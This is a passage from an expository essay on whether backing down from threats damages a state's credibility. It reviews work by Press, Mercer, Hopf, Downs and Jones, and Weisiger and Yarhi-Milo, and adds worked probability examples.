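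On those figures, replacing the leader would remove about a third of the total effect. This is a much weaker remedy than in Guisinger and Smith's model, where a new leader starts with a clean slate, but their model concerns honesty and the experiments measured a reputation for resolve. The leader mattered more when participants read that he had more influence over foreign policy. Renshon and colleagues argue that observers should attach a reputation to whoever actually makes the decisions. Replacing a dictator would therefore remove more of a country's reputation than replacing a prime minister constrained by a cabinet and a parliament.

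### How far the doubt should spread

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state that proves unreliable in one area can still be trusted in others. They imagine a teenager who says he is an expert programmer and then botches a website. If he has just moved into the neighbourhood, you might decide that he is untrustworthy and cancel your plan to let him look after your house. If you have known him since childhood and he has always done his other jobs well, you conclude that he overrates his programming and still let him look after your house.

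Downs and Jones argue that a broken agreement should lower trust in another agreement only if the same kinds of pressure affect the cost of keeping both and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. Suppose a state gains 10 from a trade treaty and 4 from a fishing treaty, and a recession raises the cost of keeping either one to 6. The state breaks the fishing treaty and keeps the trade treaty, so its trading partners have little reason to worry. If the cost had risen to 11 and the state had broken the trade treaty, its fishing partners would have had good reason to expect it to break their treaty too.

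When Downs and Jones were writing, the United States was behind on its United Nations dues but had paid its NATO bills, and officials in each organisation planned according to their own experience of American payment. After Haitian security forces turned away American troops at Port-au-Prince, an American policymaker reportedly called it a blow to the country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone then telephoned Germany to reaffirm the American security guarantee, because no German official would have thought the United States valued the two commitments equally. A small state that believed it mattered to Washington about as much as Haiti did would have had more reason to worry.

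They also warn against mistaking coercion for lost trust. Only lost trust is a credibility cost. When the United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization, it did so over China's human rights record, not because it expected China to break trade rules. A government that has lost trust in a partner cuts back cooperation where another breach would hurt the government itself. A government that wants to change a partner's behaviour cuts back where doing so will hurt the partner.

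In the town, each kind of doubt should affect a different set of rules. Doubt about the laboratory should affect every rule that depends on testing, but not the fire lane rule. Doubt about resolve should affect rules that the council values no more than the lake. If the council would rather lose the lake than let a fire engine get stuck, drivers still have reason to keep the fire lane clear. Doubt about the mayor's honesty can affect more rules because he announced them all, though he may still mean what he says about fire engines even if he habitually bluffs.

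For the argument to hold, observers have to keep a separate record for each commitment and judge how similar two commitments are. Downs and Jones concede that states may not make such fine distinctions. Someone who knows little about a speaker may fall back on a single overall impression. Observers know little about new states and new governments, and Downs and Jones expect prospective partners to test them on modest agreements before signing any whose breach would be very damaging.

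### Why doubt invites small tests

A rival can test a speaker too. Take the speaker whose expected follow-through fell from 72 to 45 per cent, and a rival who would gain 10 from a violation that went unanswered and lose 15 from one that met a response. Before the failure, the violation was worth

0.28 × 10 − 0.72 × 15 = −8.

After the first failure, the full violation is worth −1.25 to the rival, so he still holds back. But he could try a violation one tenth the size, which on its own loses him about 0.1 on average. There is a 55 per cent chance that it goes unanswered. He would then have seen a second failure, his estimate of the chance of follow-through would drop to about 33 per cent, and the full violation would be worth about 1.8 to him. A 55 per cent chance of gaining 1.8, less the 0.1 loss, makes the small test worth about 0.9. Before the first failure, the test would not have been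 worth making, because the full violation would have had a negative expected value even if the test had gone unanswered.

The first failure gives the rival a reason to find out whether he can attack, though it has not persuaded him to do so. Such probing also happened during the war in Bosnia. The example overstates what a small test can reveal because it assumes that a speaker is as likely to respond to a small violation as to a large one. If serious speakers often ignore small violations, the rival learns less when one goes unanswered.

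A speaker can restore the lost belief by keeping later commitments. In the same example, one kept commitment raises the belief in the speaker's honesty from 0.25 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.75, slightly above where it began. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, describe the general mechanism using a firm that can make high or low effort and customers who doubt its effort. If customers think there is even a small chance that the firm always makes high effort, every good product surprises them and raises that probability, so a patient firm can eventually gain their trust. A town without a laboratory cannot restore belief in its lake rule this way. It can only keep its word about other things and hope that residents who keep separate records give it some credit.

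### Promising less in order to be believed

Economists have studied a similar problem in controlling inflation. A government wants people to expect low inflation, because workers and firms that expect high inflation push up wages and prices in advance. But once people expect low inflation, the government can boost output for a while by letting inflation run higher than it promised. People know this, so they may not believe a very low inflation target.

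Suppose people expect 8 per cent inflation from a government that breaks its word. If it promises zero inflation and they give it a 30 per cent chance of keeping the promise, they expect 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 8, or 5.6 per cent. If it promises 3 per cent and they give it an 80 per cent chance, they expect 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8, or 4 per cent, so the weaker promise lowers expected inflation more.

Kostadinov and Roldán (2024), in *Reputation and the Credibility of Inflation Plans*, also account for how each plan affects what the public later believes. In their model, a government announces a path for inflation but controls inflation only imperfectly, so the public has to guess whether a miss was bad luck or a broken promise. A government without real commitment strays further from a plan that is more tempting to break, and because large departures are easier to spot, it loses its reputation faster.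 The best announcement is therefore a gradual reduction in inflation, even though nothing else in the model rewards going slowly. When the government starts with almost no reputation, 65 per cent of announced plans begin above their long-run target, and only about 2.5 per cent aim for zero inflation in the long run.

Other models also favour restraint. Dovis and Kirpalani (2019), in *Rules without Commitment*, find that when a policymaker's initial reputation is not too high, the best rule is the strictest one that an uncommitted policymaker would keep. Rojas (2023), in *Optimal Disinflation with Delegation and Limited Credibility*, recommends gradual disinflation with announced intermediate targets for a central bank that people only partly trust. Similarly, the town might start by promising fines only for discharges from the one outfall it can inspect, then add others as it hires inspectors.

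Gradual promises suit a speaker who will be tempted to break them, but one with the means and resolve to keep them may gain by proving it early. In *Evolving Reputation for Commitment*, King and Lu (2025) use professional forecasts to estimate how strongly Americans believed in their policymakers' commitment to low inflation. The estimate fell through the 1970s, reached almost zero by the end of 1980, and then recovered gradually. In their model, a committed policymaker with a poor reputation has a stronger incentive to act in ways that help the public distinguish him from an opportunist. A simulated policymaker who ignored how his actions affected his reputation took much longer to bring inflation down than the Federal Reserve did under Paul Volcker after 1981.

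Observers get much less evidence about whether a red line will be enforced than about whether a central bank will meet its inflation target. New price figures come out every month, so a central bank can miss its target slightly and recover. A red line may go untested for years, and then the response to a single violation may supply most of the evidence observers ever get.

### When the record is a poor guide

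These calculations assume that the cause of the last failure persists, so the mayor who bluffed in July is still a bluffer in August, and the council that lacked resolve still lacks it. But a government's willingness to fight may change from one dispute to the next. Sartori (2016), in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, shows that if it is very likely to change, a state gains no reputation for resolve that affects later challengers. A small chance of change has the opposite effect, because a state that fears it may be less willing to fight in future has a reason to stand firm while it still can and benefit from the reputation later. Brewster similarly argues that reputation does much less to secure compliance with international law when past actions are weak predictors of future ones.

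The calculations also assume that all observers have the same information. In practice, an ally may know that a government lacked the aircraft to respond, while a rival thinks it had plenty. With the numbers used for the town, the ally's belief in the government's resolve would stay at 0.6 and the rival's would fall to 0.23 after the same event. The government could explain itself to its ally in private, but telling the rival would reveal the shortage of aircraft.

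Bayes' rule describes how observers should use a speaker's record if they use it at all. But under Press's current calculus theory, they would judge credibility mostly by the speaker's present power and interests.

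## The case that past retreats do not damage credibility

Press, Mercer and Hopf each looked for historical cases in which a government saw another state back down and then believed it less, and each concluded that this seldom happens. Press thinks leaders in a crisis judge an opponent's threats by its current power and interests rather than its record. Mercer thinks they do consider the record but attribute an enemy's retreats to circumstances rather than weak resolve. Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew lessons from American defeats in the Third World but did not conclude that the United States would fail to defend its more important interests elsewhere.

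### Power and interests

Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) sets current calculus theory against past actions theory, which he called the conventional wisdom. According to past actions theory, decision makers judge an enemy's threats by its history of keeping or breaking commitments. According to current calculus theory, they judge each threat by whether the enemy has the power to carry it out and an interest in doing so.

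A leader in a crisis needs to know whether an opponent will fight over a particular place in a particular month. According to this argument, that depends on the forces the opponent has now and what it stands to lose now. Its last retreat is a poor guide, because it may have had a smaller army then and cared less about what was at stake. A leader who could lose his country by guessing wrong will study the opponent's current forces and stakes, even though that is harder than relying on its record.

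Past actions theory and current calculus theory often make the same prediction. If a weak state has always backed down, both imply that nobody will believe its next threat. To tell the theories apart, Press needed cases in which a state's record and its current power led to different predictions, such as a state that kept backing down while its armed forces grew. Past actions theory predicts that such a state will lose credibility, while current calculus theory predicts that it will gain some.

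Press also needed to know what officials really thought, and a president facing a threat has reasons to sound unimpressed in public whatever he believes. Press therefore used official transcripts and declassified memos of high-stakes decisions, as HuffPost describes, rather than public statements. He could then check whether officials' estimates of an enemy's credibility rose and fell with its record or with the balance of power, and see what reasons they gave each other.

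### German views of Britain and France

Some German generals were alarmed by Allied warnings about Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1938, even though Britain and France had already let Hitler send troops into the Rhineland and annex Austria. If they had judged the Allies by that record, they would have dismissed the warnings. Ludwig Beck, the army's chief of staff, resigned in August after arguing that an attack on Czechoslovakia would bring a war with Britain and France that Germany would lose. That month, Hitler lectured his commanders for almost three hours, and a few of the generals then tried to point out defects in Germany's preparations. General Alfred Jodl recorded the scene in his diary, and PHDN, a history website, reproduces the entry from the Nuremberg trial record.

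In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), Press concludes that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it shifted towards Germany.

People who think retreats damage credibility usually respond by quoting Hitler. In August 1939, shortly before he invaded Poland, he told his generals: "Our enemies are worms. I saw them in Munich." At Munich, eleven months earlier, Britain and France had agreed to let him take the Czech borderlands. Press replies that Hitler and his officers reasoned largely from their assessments of the military balance, and The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'* repeats this argument.

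The events of 1939 cannot show whether credibility depends on a state's record or on the military balance, because both had turned against the Allies. The Allies had given way at Munich, and Germany had since become stronger. The retreat partly caused the shift in the balance, since Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications along with the territory it ceded, and Germany seized its weapons when it occupied the rest of the country in March 1939. A retreat can therefore make later threats less believable even if nobody cares about the record, because the side that retreated gave away something it needed. The summer of 1938 is better evidence for Press, because experienced German officers expected the Allies to fight when their record was already poor but the balance still favoured them.

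### American and British views of Soviet threats

Press's other cases come from the Cold War. In late 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to sign a German peace treaty and end their occupation rights in Berlin. He gave President Kennedy an almost identical ultimatum in June 1961, according to the Washington Examiner's *Eyeball to Eyeball*. Khrushchev let both deadlines pass without interfering with Western access to the city.

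Past actions theory implies that American and British officials should have believed Khrushchev less each time he failed to carry out a threat. Press found in *What causes credibility?*, the 2001 doctoral thesis behind his book, that they believed him more between 1958 and 1962, as Soviet nuclear forces grew. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy's advisers feared that any American attack on Cuba would bring a Soviet attack on Berlin, even though many of them had watched Khrushchev let his Berlin deadline lapse only a year before.

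Khrushchev made the same demand about Berlin more than once, to largely the same audience, so Berlin is close to an ideal case for testing whether retreats damage a reputation. Even if Schelling is read narrowly, as claiming that a retreat matters mainly between two rivals who keep confronting each other, Khrushchev should have lost credibility.

However, American caution over Cuba does not show that Khrushchev had lost none. Suppose that attacking Cuba was worth 10 to the United States and that a war over Berlin would cost it 1,000. If the probability of a Soviet response is p, attacking makes sense only when

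10 − 1,000p > 0,

so p must be below 1 per cent. Officials whose estimate had dropped from 60 per cent to 20 would have behaved exactly as before. Press relied on what officials said they expected as well as on what they did, which helps. But people who cannot afford to be wrong may talk about a risk as if it were a certainty.

Khrushchev's record was also less clearly one of bluffing than his missed deadlines suggest. The 1958 ultimatum brought the Western powers to a conference on Germany, and in August 1961 East Germany closed the border and began to build the Berlin Wall. An American official could reasonably have concluded that Khrushchev missed his deadlines but eventually acted.

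Archival records show that American and British leaders worried constantly about their own reputations but paid little attention to the Soviet one, which is harder for critics to explain. The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"* quotes Press's description of leaders who take care to keep their own commitments but "do not pay attention to whether their adversaries are keeping or breaking commitments". Because these officials wrote about reputation all the time, it is odd that they did not mention Khrushchev's if they thought it was poor. This makes it less likely that they considered an enemy's record too obvious to write down, as a critic might argue. The article suggests that leaders may assume their opponents are inherently more aggressive than they are themselves, which is close to Mercer's explanation.

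### Character and circumstance

Mercer drew on attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain one another's behaviour, which they may do by character or by circumstances. Someone who thinks a colleague missed a meeting because he is lazy will expect him to miss others, but someone who thinks his train broke down will not. A reputation can form only from explanations based on character, because circumstances change.

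Mercer argued in *Reputation and international politics* (1996) that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. An enemy usually welcomes a state's retreat and so tends to attribute it to circumstances, while an ally who dislikes the same retreat tends to attribute it to the state's character.

| What the state did | How an adversary explains it | How an ally explains it |
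|---|---|---|
| Stood firm | Unwelcome, so character: a reputation for resolve can form | Welcome, so circumstances: no reputation forms |
| Backed down | Welcome, so circumstances: no reputation forms | Unwelcome, so character: a reputation for weakness can form |

A government that backs down loses little credibility with its enemies, who will think it had no choice this time. It also gains little credibility with its allies by fighting, since they will assume it fought for its own reasons. Mercer concluded that a reputation for resolve is not worth a war.

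Mercer tests his argument against deterrence theory, which he takes to mean that states should predict how another state will behave in the next crisis from how it behaved in the last. He gives a chapter each to the first Moroccan crisis, the Bosnian crisis and the Agadir crisis, which all took place in the decade before the First World War and involved many of the same governments.

The first crisis began in March 1905, when Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier to challenge French ambitions in Morocco. German pressure forced France's foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, to resign. At a conference in Algeciras the next year, Britain supported France, and Germany accepted an outcome that mostly suited the French. Deterrence theory predicts that this support would make France more confident of British resolve. Mercer's theory predicts that the French would attribute it to Britain's own interest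 in checking Germany and keep worrying about whether Britain would support them next time.

In October 1908, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina. Russia protested, then gave way in March 1909 after Germany demanded that it accept the annexation. Vienna and Berlin could attribute the retreat to Russia's character and expect it to give way again, or to an army that had not recovered from its defeat by Japan in 1905. Mercer's theory predicts the second explanation, which gives no reason to expect another retreat once the army has been rebuilt. In 1914, Russia went to war rather than give way again.

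Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir in July 1911 while France was tightening its hold on the country. The French and British took the gunboat seriously, even though Germany had backed down over Morocco five years earlier and, by the logic of deterrence theory, they could have treated it as a bluff. After a public British warning, Germany settled for a piece of the French Congo.

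Mercer found that leaders in these crises worried about their reputations, often mistakenly. *Credibility and War Powers*, an essay for constitutional lawyers, adds that opponents sometimes found a state's threats more credible after it had backed down. One possible reason is that a government that has just been humiliated cannot easily withstand another humiliation. But an opponent who reasons this way is still judging the state by its record, even though he draws the opposite conclusion from the one deterrence theorists expect.

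Mercer extended the argument to the Korean War in a 2013 article, excerpted in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel 2013). When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed that European allies were in a state of "near-panic" about whether the United States would act. The French were in fact worried that American resolve would drag them into a major war over a place of little strategic value. Acheson later feared that China's leaders thought the United States too weak to make a stand, but Mao Zedong believed that the Americans meant to destroy his revolution, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

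Korea shows that Acheson misread his audience. It is weaker evidence about retreats, because the United States did not retreat and we cannot know what the French would have thought if it had. Mao's view of the Americans also fits both theories, since they had stood firm, which he disliked.

Some evidence goes against the table's prediction about enemies. The 2007 article *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* examines how militant Islamists saw American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world from the 1980s onwards. It disputes Mercer's claim that welcome acts do not create a reputation for weakness. Militants had motives to see their enemies as weak, and these biases undercut any reputation for resolve an enemy might have earned by standing firm. The article still warns against fighting wars for reputation, because fighting will not change the minds of an audience determined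 to see weakness.

Mercer's theory also allows for more damage than his slogans suggest. He ended his 2013 discussion with the claim that "reputations do not matter". Yet reputations can form in two of the four cases his theory covers, and in one of these an ally that has been let down concludes that its partner is weak. On this theory, a government that abandons a commitment should worry more about its reputation with allies than with enemies.

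### What Soviet leaders learned

Hopf asked whether American defeats in the Third World emboldened the Soviet Union, as American presidents feared. The United States had fought in several poor countries mainly to show Moscow that it would fight elsewhere. If the policy made sense, Soviet leaders should have become bolder after American losses and more cautious after American victories.

Hopf's *Peripheral Visions* (1994) covers both Soviet gains and Soviet losses. The gains include Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua, and the losses include Ghana in 1966, the Middle East between 1967 and 1980, and Grenada in 1983. Hopf regarded Vietnam as a crucial case because the United States had staked so much on it and lost. He found that Soviet officials did not conclude from the defeat that Americans lacked resolve. They were surprised that the United States would sacrifice so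 much for something so marginal to its interests.

Soviet leaders did not draw the expected lesson from American victories either. The United States overthrew Grenada's government with a quick invasion in 1983, but Soviet leaders drew far more discouraging lessons from the Middle East, where Washington had used aid and diplomatic leverage to win over Soviet clients. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, had settled beliefs about the world, and new information did little to change them.

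Hopf found that Soviet leaders did learn from past events, but their lessons concerned the region where the events took place and the tools the Americans had used. Downs and Jones similarly argue that breaking a treaty lowers trust only in commitments that resemble it.

Vietnam is also limited as evidence about unenforced red lines, because the United States lost more than 58,000 people there before it left. Fighting for years before giving up shows great willingness to accept losses, while announcing a limit and then doing nothing shows none. Even a strict believer in past actions theory might therefore expect Soviet officials to have been impressed by the American effort in Vietnam. Hopf also had to rely mainly on Soviet speeches and publications, because the archives were still largely closed. Officials had less reason to be candid in those sources than in the private memos that Press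 used.

### Advice for presidents

Marquez (2014), in *Daryl Press in "The Atlantic"*, quotes Press as saying that credibility, "at least during crises", comes from power and interests rather than past behaviour. In a longer extract published by Dartmouth, his university, he adds that countries that fought to build a reputation for resolve wasted vast sums of money and thousands of lives. He and Jennifer Lind made the same case about Syria in a May 2013 article, which Dartmouth (2013) summarized. They thought it absurd that North Korea's leader would read American reluctance to intervene in Syria as permission to conquer South Korea.

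The argument has legal implications. *Credibility and War Powers* points out that the Justice Department cited American credibility in opinions on the president's power to use force in Somalia, Haiti and Libya. If the sceptics are right, the department treated a mistaken theory of foreign policy as a reason to let presidents use force.

In *It is Time to Drive a Stake into the Heart…*, Pfundstein Chamberlain (2016) studied every international crisis between 1945 and 2007 in which the United States threatened force to make a state change what it was already doing. When the target refused, the United States always carried out the threat. Targets gave in to 55 per cent of these threats during the Cold War but only 25 per cent afterwards. The rate should have risen if a record of carrying out threats makes later ones more effective.

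She also looked at states that the United States threatened repeatedly. The United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in 1991, but it could not compel Iraq to admit weapons inspectors later in the decade or to give in to American demands in 2003. Muammar Gaddafi, whose country the United States had bombed in 1986, ignored President Obama's demand in March 2011 that his forces halt their advance on the rebel city of Benghazi.

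These figures show that keeping threats does not guarantee that later ones will succeed, but they cannot show that breaking threats is harmless, because the United States never broke one in her data. After 1990 the United States was also much stronger than the states it threatened. It may have got its way with the more timid ones without an explicit threat, so that its explicit threats went mostly to states more likely to resist.

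Her account of Saddam Hussein fits poorly with the argument that past retreats do not damage credibility. She reports that he resisted in 2003 because he had survived earlier American attacks and doubted that the United States would do what it took to overthrow him. She treats this as a belief about resolve rather than credibility, since he expected some kind of attack. But he based that belief on what the Americans had done before, and it led him to underestimate what they would do next.

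Policy writers have continued to make the sceptical case, as in Foreign Policy's *America Has an Unhealthy Obsession With Credibility* (2022), but they usually state it more strongly than the research supports. Press limited his claim to crises, but others tend to omit the qualifier "at least during crises" when they repeat it.

### Whether anyone holds the theory they refuted

In *Fighting for Credibility* (2016), Harvey and Mitton accuse all three sceptics of attacking a straw man. They know of no prominent deterrence theorist who thinks that past behaviour alone determines credibility, or that a state should fight for its credibility whatever the balance of power and interests. In their version of deterrence theory, a threat is credible if the speaker defines the forbidden act, shows commitment to the interest at stake, has the capability to respond and demonstrates resolve. Past conduct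 matters because it bears on resolve, though it matters more in some crises than in others. They add that researchers already knew the extreme version of the theory was weak. Paul Huth's 1997 review of deterrence studies had found little support for a strong interdependence of commitments.

Dafoe and colleagues similarly criticized how Press and Mercer specified the theory they were testing. The criticism describes the scholarship fairly. By setting a state's record against its power and interests, Press implied that observers must use one or the other, when they could use both.

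The sceptics reply that officials acted on the extreme version of the theory even if professors did not hold it. Harvey and Mitton say that no policymaker would ever endorse past actions theory as a guide to action. But a 1965 Defense Department memo, which Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo cite in War on the Rocks, attributed 70 per cent of the justification for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. That weighting leaves some room for interests, but it is close enough to the theory to make the theory worth refuting. Harvey and Mitton themselves credit the three sceptics with a vital reminder that fighting solely for a reputation is foolish.

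The sceptics can also cite Berlin, where their case does not depend on what anyone said about Vietnam. Even if the record carries only some weight, as moderate deterrence theorists hold, Khrushchev's four years of broken threats over the city should have lowered his credibility somewhat, but according to Press, it rose. A moderate can reply that growing Soviet power outweighed a real loss of reputation, so Khrushchev would have been more credible still if he had never bluffed. Nothing in the archives can rule that out, although officials who had marked down his credibility for bluffing would probably have mentioned it.

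Harvey and Mitton also object to the choice of cases. Mercer and Press together study seven cases, all involving great powers and some more than a century old. The Kaiser sending a gunboat is very different from a superpower threatening a small dictatorship. Great powers spend heavily on studying each other, so they may rely less on an opponent's record than a small state would, or a state facing an unfamiliar government. Larger statistical studies and experiments give more support than these case studies do to the view that reputation matters.

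### How observers learn what a state wants

Current calculus theory requires observers to know an opponent's interests as well as its power. Observers can count an opponent's missiles, but they cannot directly measure how much it cares about what is at stake, so they might well want to know how it behaved in the past.

A rival's judgement of a government's present interests can depend on its past retreats, even if he never mentions them. Suppose he thinks an island is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8 to the government that owns it, and knows that defending it would cost 5. He seizes a nearby reef, which the government values just as much and could defend at the same cost, and the government does nothing. He now knows that the value is 2, because the government would have defended a reef worth 8. A year later he plans to take the island, and he tells his generals that the government does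 not care enough about it to fight. A historian who read the minutes would find a judgement about present interests and no mention of the reef.

If the government had meanwhile bought ships that cut the cost of defending the island to 1, it would fight whether the island was worth 2 or 8. The rival could then reasonably ignore the reef. Press's theory works best in cases like this, where power has changed enough to outweigh any doubt about interests, and Soviet power was changing quickly between 1958 and 1962.

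In 1982 Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain would not fight for the Falkland Islands because it had always negotiated over its colonies since the Suez crisis of 1956. After Argentina invaded, its representatives said only that Britain did not value the islands enough to go to war. Anyone who read only the papers from the crisis itself would have found a "current calculus" judgment about Britain's interests and missed that it came from Britain's past conduct. That record misled Costa Méndez, since Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands, but he had certainly relied on it.

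Fearon argues that everyone knows an opponent's record before a crisis begins. Leaders have already taken it into account by then, so they spend the crisis discussing news, such as which divisions have moved. A search of crisis documents will therefore tend to turn up talk of the military balance even if the record shaped what officials believed at the start.

Press anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that if decision makers used an adversary's history to judge its interests or power, that would be evidence that reputations matter. He did not find such reasoning in his documents, though he paid more attention to whether officials cited the record directly. Sceptics can also argue that many interests are clear without any record, as in Schelling's example of California. The record should matter most when outsiders cannot easily see how much a commitment is worth to the speaker,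 as is often true of red lines about distant places or unfamiliar technologies.

### A sign without a dog

If Press is right, a speaker who draws a line he cannot enforce loses little credibility, because observers can see that he lacks the means and disbelieve him from the start. Similarly, a burglar who has watched a house for a week and knows it has no dog will ignore a sign warning of one, and he learns nothing new about the householder when no dog appears.

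During the Syrian war, Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, asked whether a red line might be worth drawing even as a bluff, if failing to follow through does no harm. Current calculus theory holds that adversaries judge a threat by the speaker's present power and interests, not by past behavior. On this view, a failed bluff would not damage the speaker's credibility, but the bluff could work only on an adversary who overestimates the speaker's means.

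When that burglar finds the yard empty, he may tell others, and the sign will stop deterring them too. Press could accept this as a loss of credibility and keep his theory, because the burglars have learned about the householder's present power, not his character.

On Mercer's theory, an ally that relied on a threat will interpret a retreat differently from an adversary. Because the ally wanted the threat to be real, it will attribute the failure to enforce it to the character of the state that made it, and it may start to doubt that state's other commitments.

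## The evidence that past conduct does affect credibility

Press looked for the effects of a state's record in the papers of leaders who were already in a crisis. If Fearon is right that leaders have taken the record into account by then, it should matter most earlier, when a rival is still deciding whether to start a dispute. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) therefore asked in *Revisiting Reputation* whether other states challenge a country more often after it has backed down, and found that they do.

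### Who gets challenged

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a database of 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether the first had started a dispute with the second and whether the second had recently backed down against any country. They left out disputes started by the second country, because a government that has backed down sometimes looks for a fight to repair its image. For example, when Cambodia seized an American container ship, the Mayaguez, soon after the fall of Saigon in 1975, President Gerald Ford responded aggressively to show that the United States still had resolve.

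The effect of many disputes on a country's reputation is unclear. Egypt lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973, but it showed that it was willing to fight by attacking despite its military weakness. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore gave a country a bad record only if it yielded without using force, and a good record only if it used force and won. They assumed that the effect fades, so a retreat counted fully in the following year and lost a tenth of its weight each year after that.

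| Comparison | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against no yielding in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the country it yielded to | About 60 per cent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, against no such yielding in ten years | More than 15 times as high, for challenges over territory |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50 per cent higher |

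One country is unlikely to challenge another particular country in a given year, so the chance is still small when doubled. Several measures of power and geography mattered more than a recent retreat. But a recent retreat mattered slightly more than whether both countries were full democracies or one was a full autocracy, and the peace between democracies is among the best-known findings in the field.

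A country that gets into many disputes has more chances to yield and faces more challenges. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo adjusted for this by counting each country's disputes over the previous ten years. Without the adjustment, a country that had just yielded was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge. The benefit of a victory appears only with the adjustment, so the evidence that a good record protects a country is weaker than the evidence that a bad one harms it.

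They also tried a score that uses a country's whole recent record. Each dispute gets a weight of 0.9 if it happened last year, 0.8 if it happened the year before, and so on. The score is the weighted number of retreats minus the weighted number of victories, divided by the weighted number of all disputes. A country that fought to a stalemate last year, backed down two years ago and won five years ago would score

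(0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.14,

which is slightly bad on a scale from −1 to 1. This score predicted challenges about as well as the simpler measure.

The effect was larger when the analysis included the country that had just won the concession. This fits poorly with Mercer's expectation that enemies would draw no lesson from a retreat. Mercer could reply that circumstances sometimes last, so a rival who thinks a country yielded because its army was weak can challenge it again while the army is still weak, without believing anything about the country's character.

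That reply also shows why the figures cannot distinguish a lack of resolve from a lack of means. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo adjusted for each country's share of the world's population, economic output and military strength, but a country can be strong overall and have no ships. If it gives up an island because it has no ships, its neighbours may well demand another, however determined they think it is. A country can also yield without having threatened anyone, so the figures show what follows a retreat, which may or may not have involved an empty threat.

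### Which observers, issues and leaders

The 60 per cent increase among countries that had only watched is the best statistical evidence that a retreat can damage credibility beyond the dispute itself. Even the narrow reading of Schelling predicts that the rival who won will press again, but bystanders have to learn from a dispute they took no part in.

In *How Reputation Matters in International Relations*, Crescenzi proposes that a state looks at how another has treated third parties when deciding whether to negotiate with it or fight. His historical example is Tsar Alexander I, who anticipated Napoleon's 1812 invasion of Russia partly because of how Napoleon had behaved towards other states. Alexander was judging how aggressive Napoleon was, not whether he carried out his threats, so the case supports the general idea that states learn from how others treat third parties more than any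 claim about red lines.

Yielding over territory has a much larger effect, but part of it may come from unsettled quarrels, since the figure includes neighbours that won one border district and may have come back for the next. Countries that had yielded over something other than territory were only slightly more likely to face a territorial challenge, and the difference could have been due to chance. Disputes over who should govern a country showed a similar pattern to those over territory, but disputes over policy did not, perhaps because policy disputes vary so much. These results fit Downs and Jones's view that doubt should spread mainly between similar commitments.

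In a War on the Rocks article, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo pointed to similar findings outside military disputes. Countries that keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms, and governments that make concessions to separatist rebels face more challenges than those that refuse. Researchers have also found that reputation affects government borrowing and economic sanctions.

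Pfundstein Chamberlain, whose study of American threats had suggested otherwise, replied in War on the Rocks that a state's record probably does influence its adversaries. She still rejected the claim that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The two positions are compatible, because a retreat can attract challengers even if fighting a war somewhere else would not deter them.

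In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Robert Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler wrote that recent books had clarified when observers are most likely to use a state's reputation and had brought scholars closer to agreeing that reputation matters. But the books explained more about the situations in which observers judge a state than about the observers themselves. They left it unclear why two people who watch the same retreat can draw different lessons from it.

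How long a retreat counts against a country is also uncertain. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assumed the ten-year fade and tried other rates, but they did not set out to measure how quickly observers forget. They found no detectable difference in the likelihood of a challenge between countries where the leader who had backed down was still in office and those where that leader had left.

### The retreats that never happened

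As with audience costs, the cases that historians can study are not a fair sample, because governments choose when to back down. Suppose each of ten governments would lose 5 units by standing firm. If they backed down, five would lose 8 through later challenges and the other five would lose only 1. The first five therefore stand firm and the others back down. A historian who studied the retreats would find an average loss of 1, but if all ten governments had backed down, the average would have been 4.5.

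Rivals also choose which threats to test, and they mostly avoid testing the ones they believe. If a good record persuades a rival not to start a crisis, there is no crisis for Press or Mercer to study. The crises they can study therefore include too many threats that rivals doubted from the start. Renshon and colleagues argue that such choices generally make the harm from a bad reputation look smaller than it is.

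Bias can also exaggerate the effect of past conduct. A country whose army is decaying may yield this year and be challenged next year because of that decay, which would make the retreat look like the cause. To guard against this, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times, and a recent retreat still predicted a challenge. This test rules out lasting differences between countries, such as geography, as the explanation, but not a recent decline that their measure of strength misses.

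Counting challenges also leaves out the size of the demands. A neighbour that would have challenged a country anyway may demand more if that country has a poor record, such as a province instead of a village. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo expected this but could not measure it, because nobody knows what the neighbour would have demanded from a country with a better record.

### What people do when they know the record

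Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing what respondents are told about a country's past conduct. In the experiment by Renshon and colleagues, 1,804 Americans estimated how likely country A was to stand firm in a territorial dispute with country B. The average estimate was 80 per cent if A had stood firm before and 35 per cent if it had backed down. In the more detailed scenario about Iran, the averages were 66 and 32 per cent.

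Renshon and colleagues also varied whether A was stronger than B, weaker or about equal. The record mattered about as much in each case. Under a strict version of current calculus theory, it should not have mattered once participants knew the balance of power. However, they still had to guess how much A cared about the territory, and may have used the record to do so.

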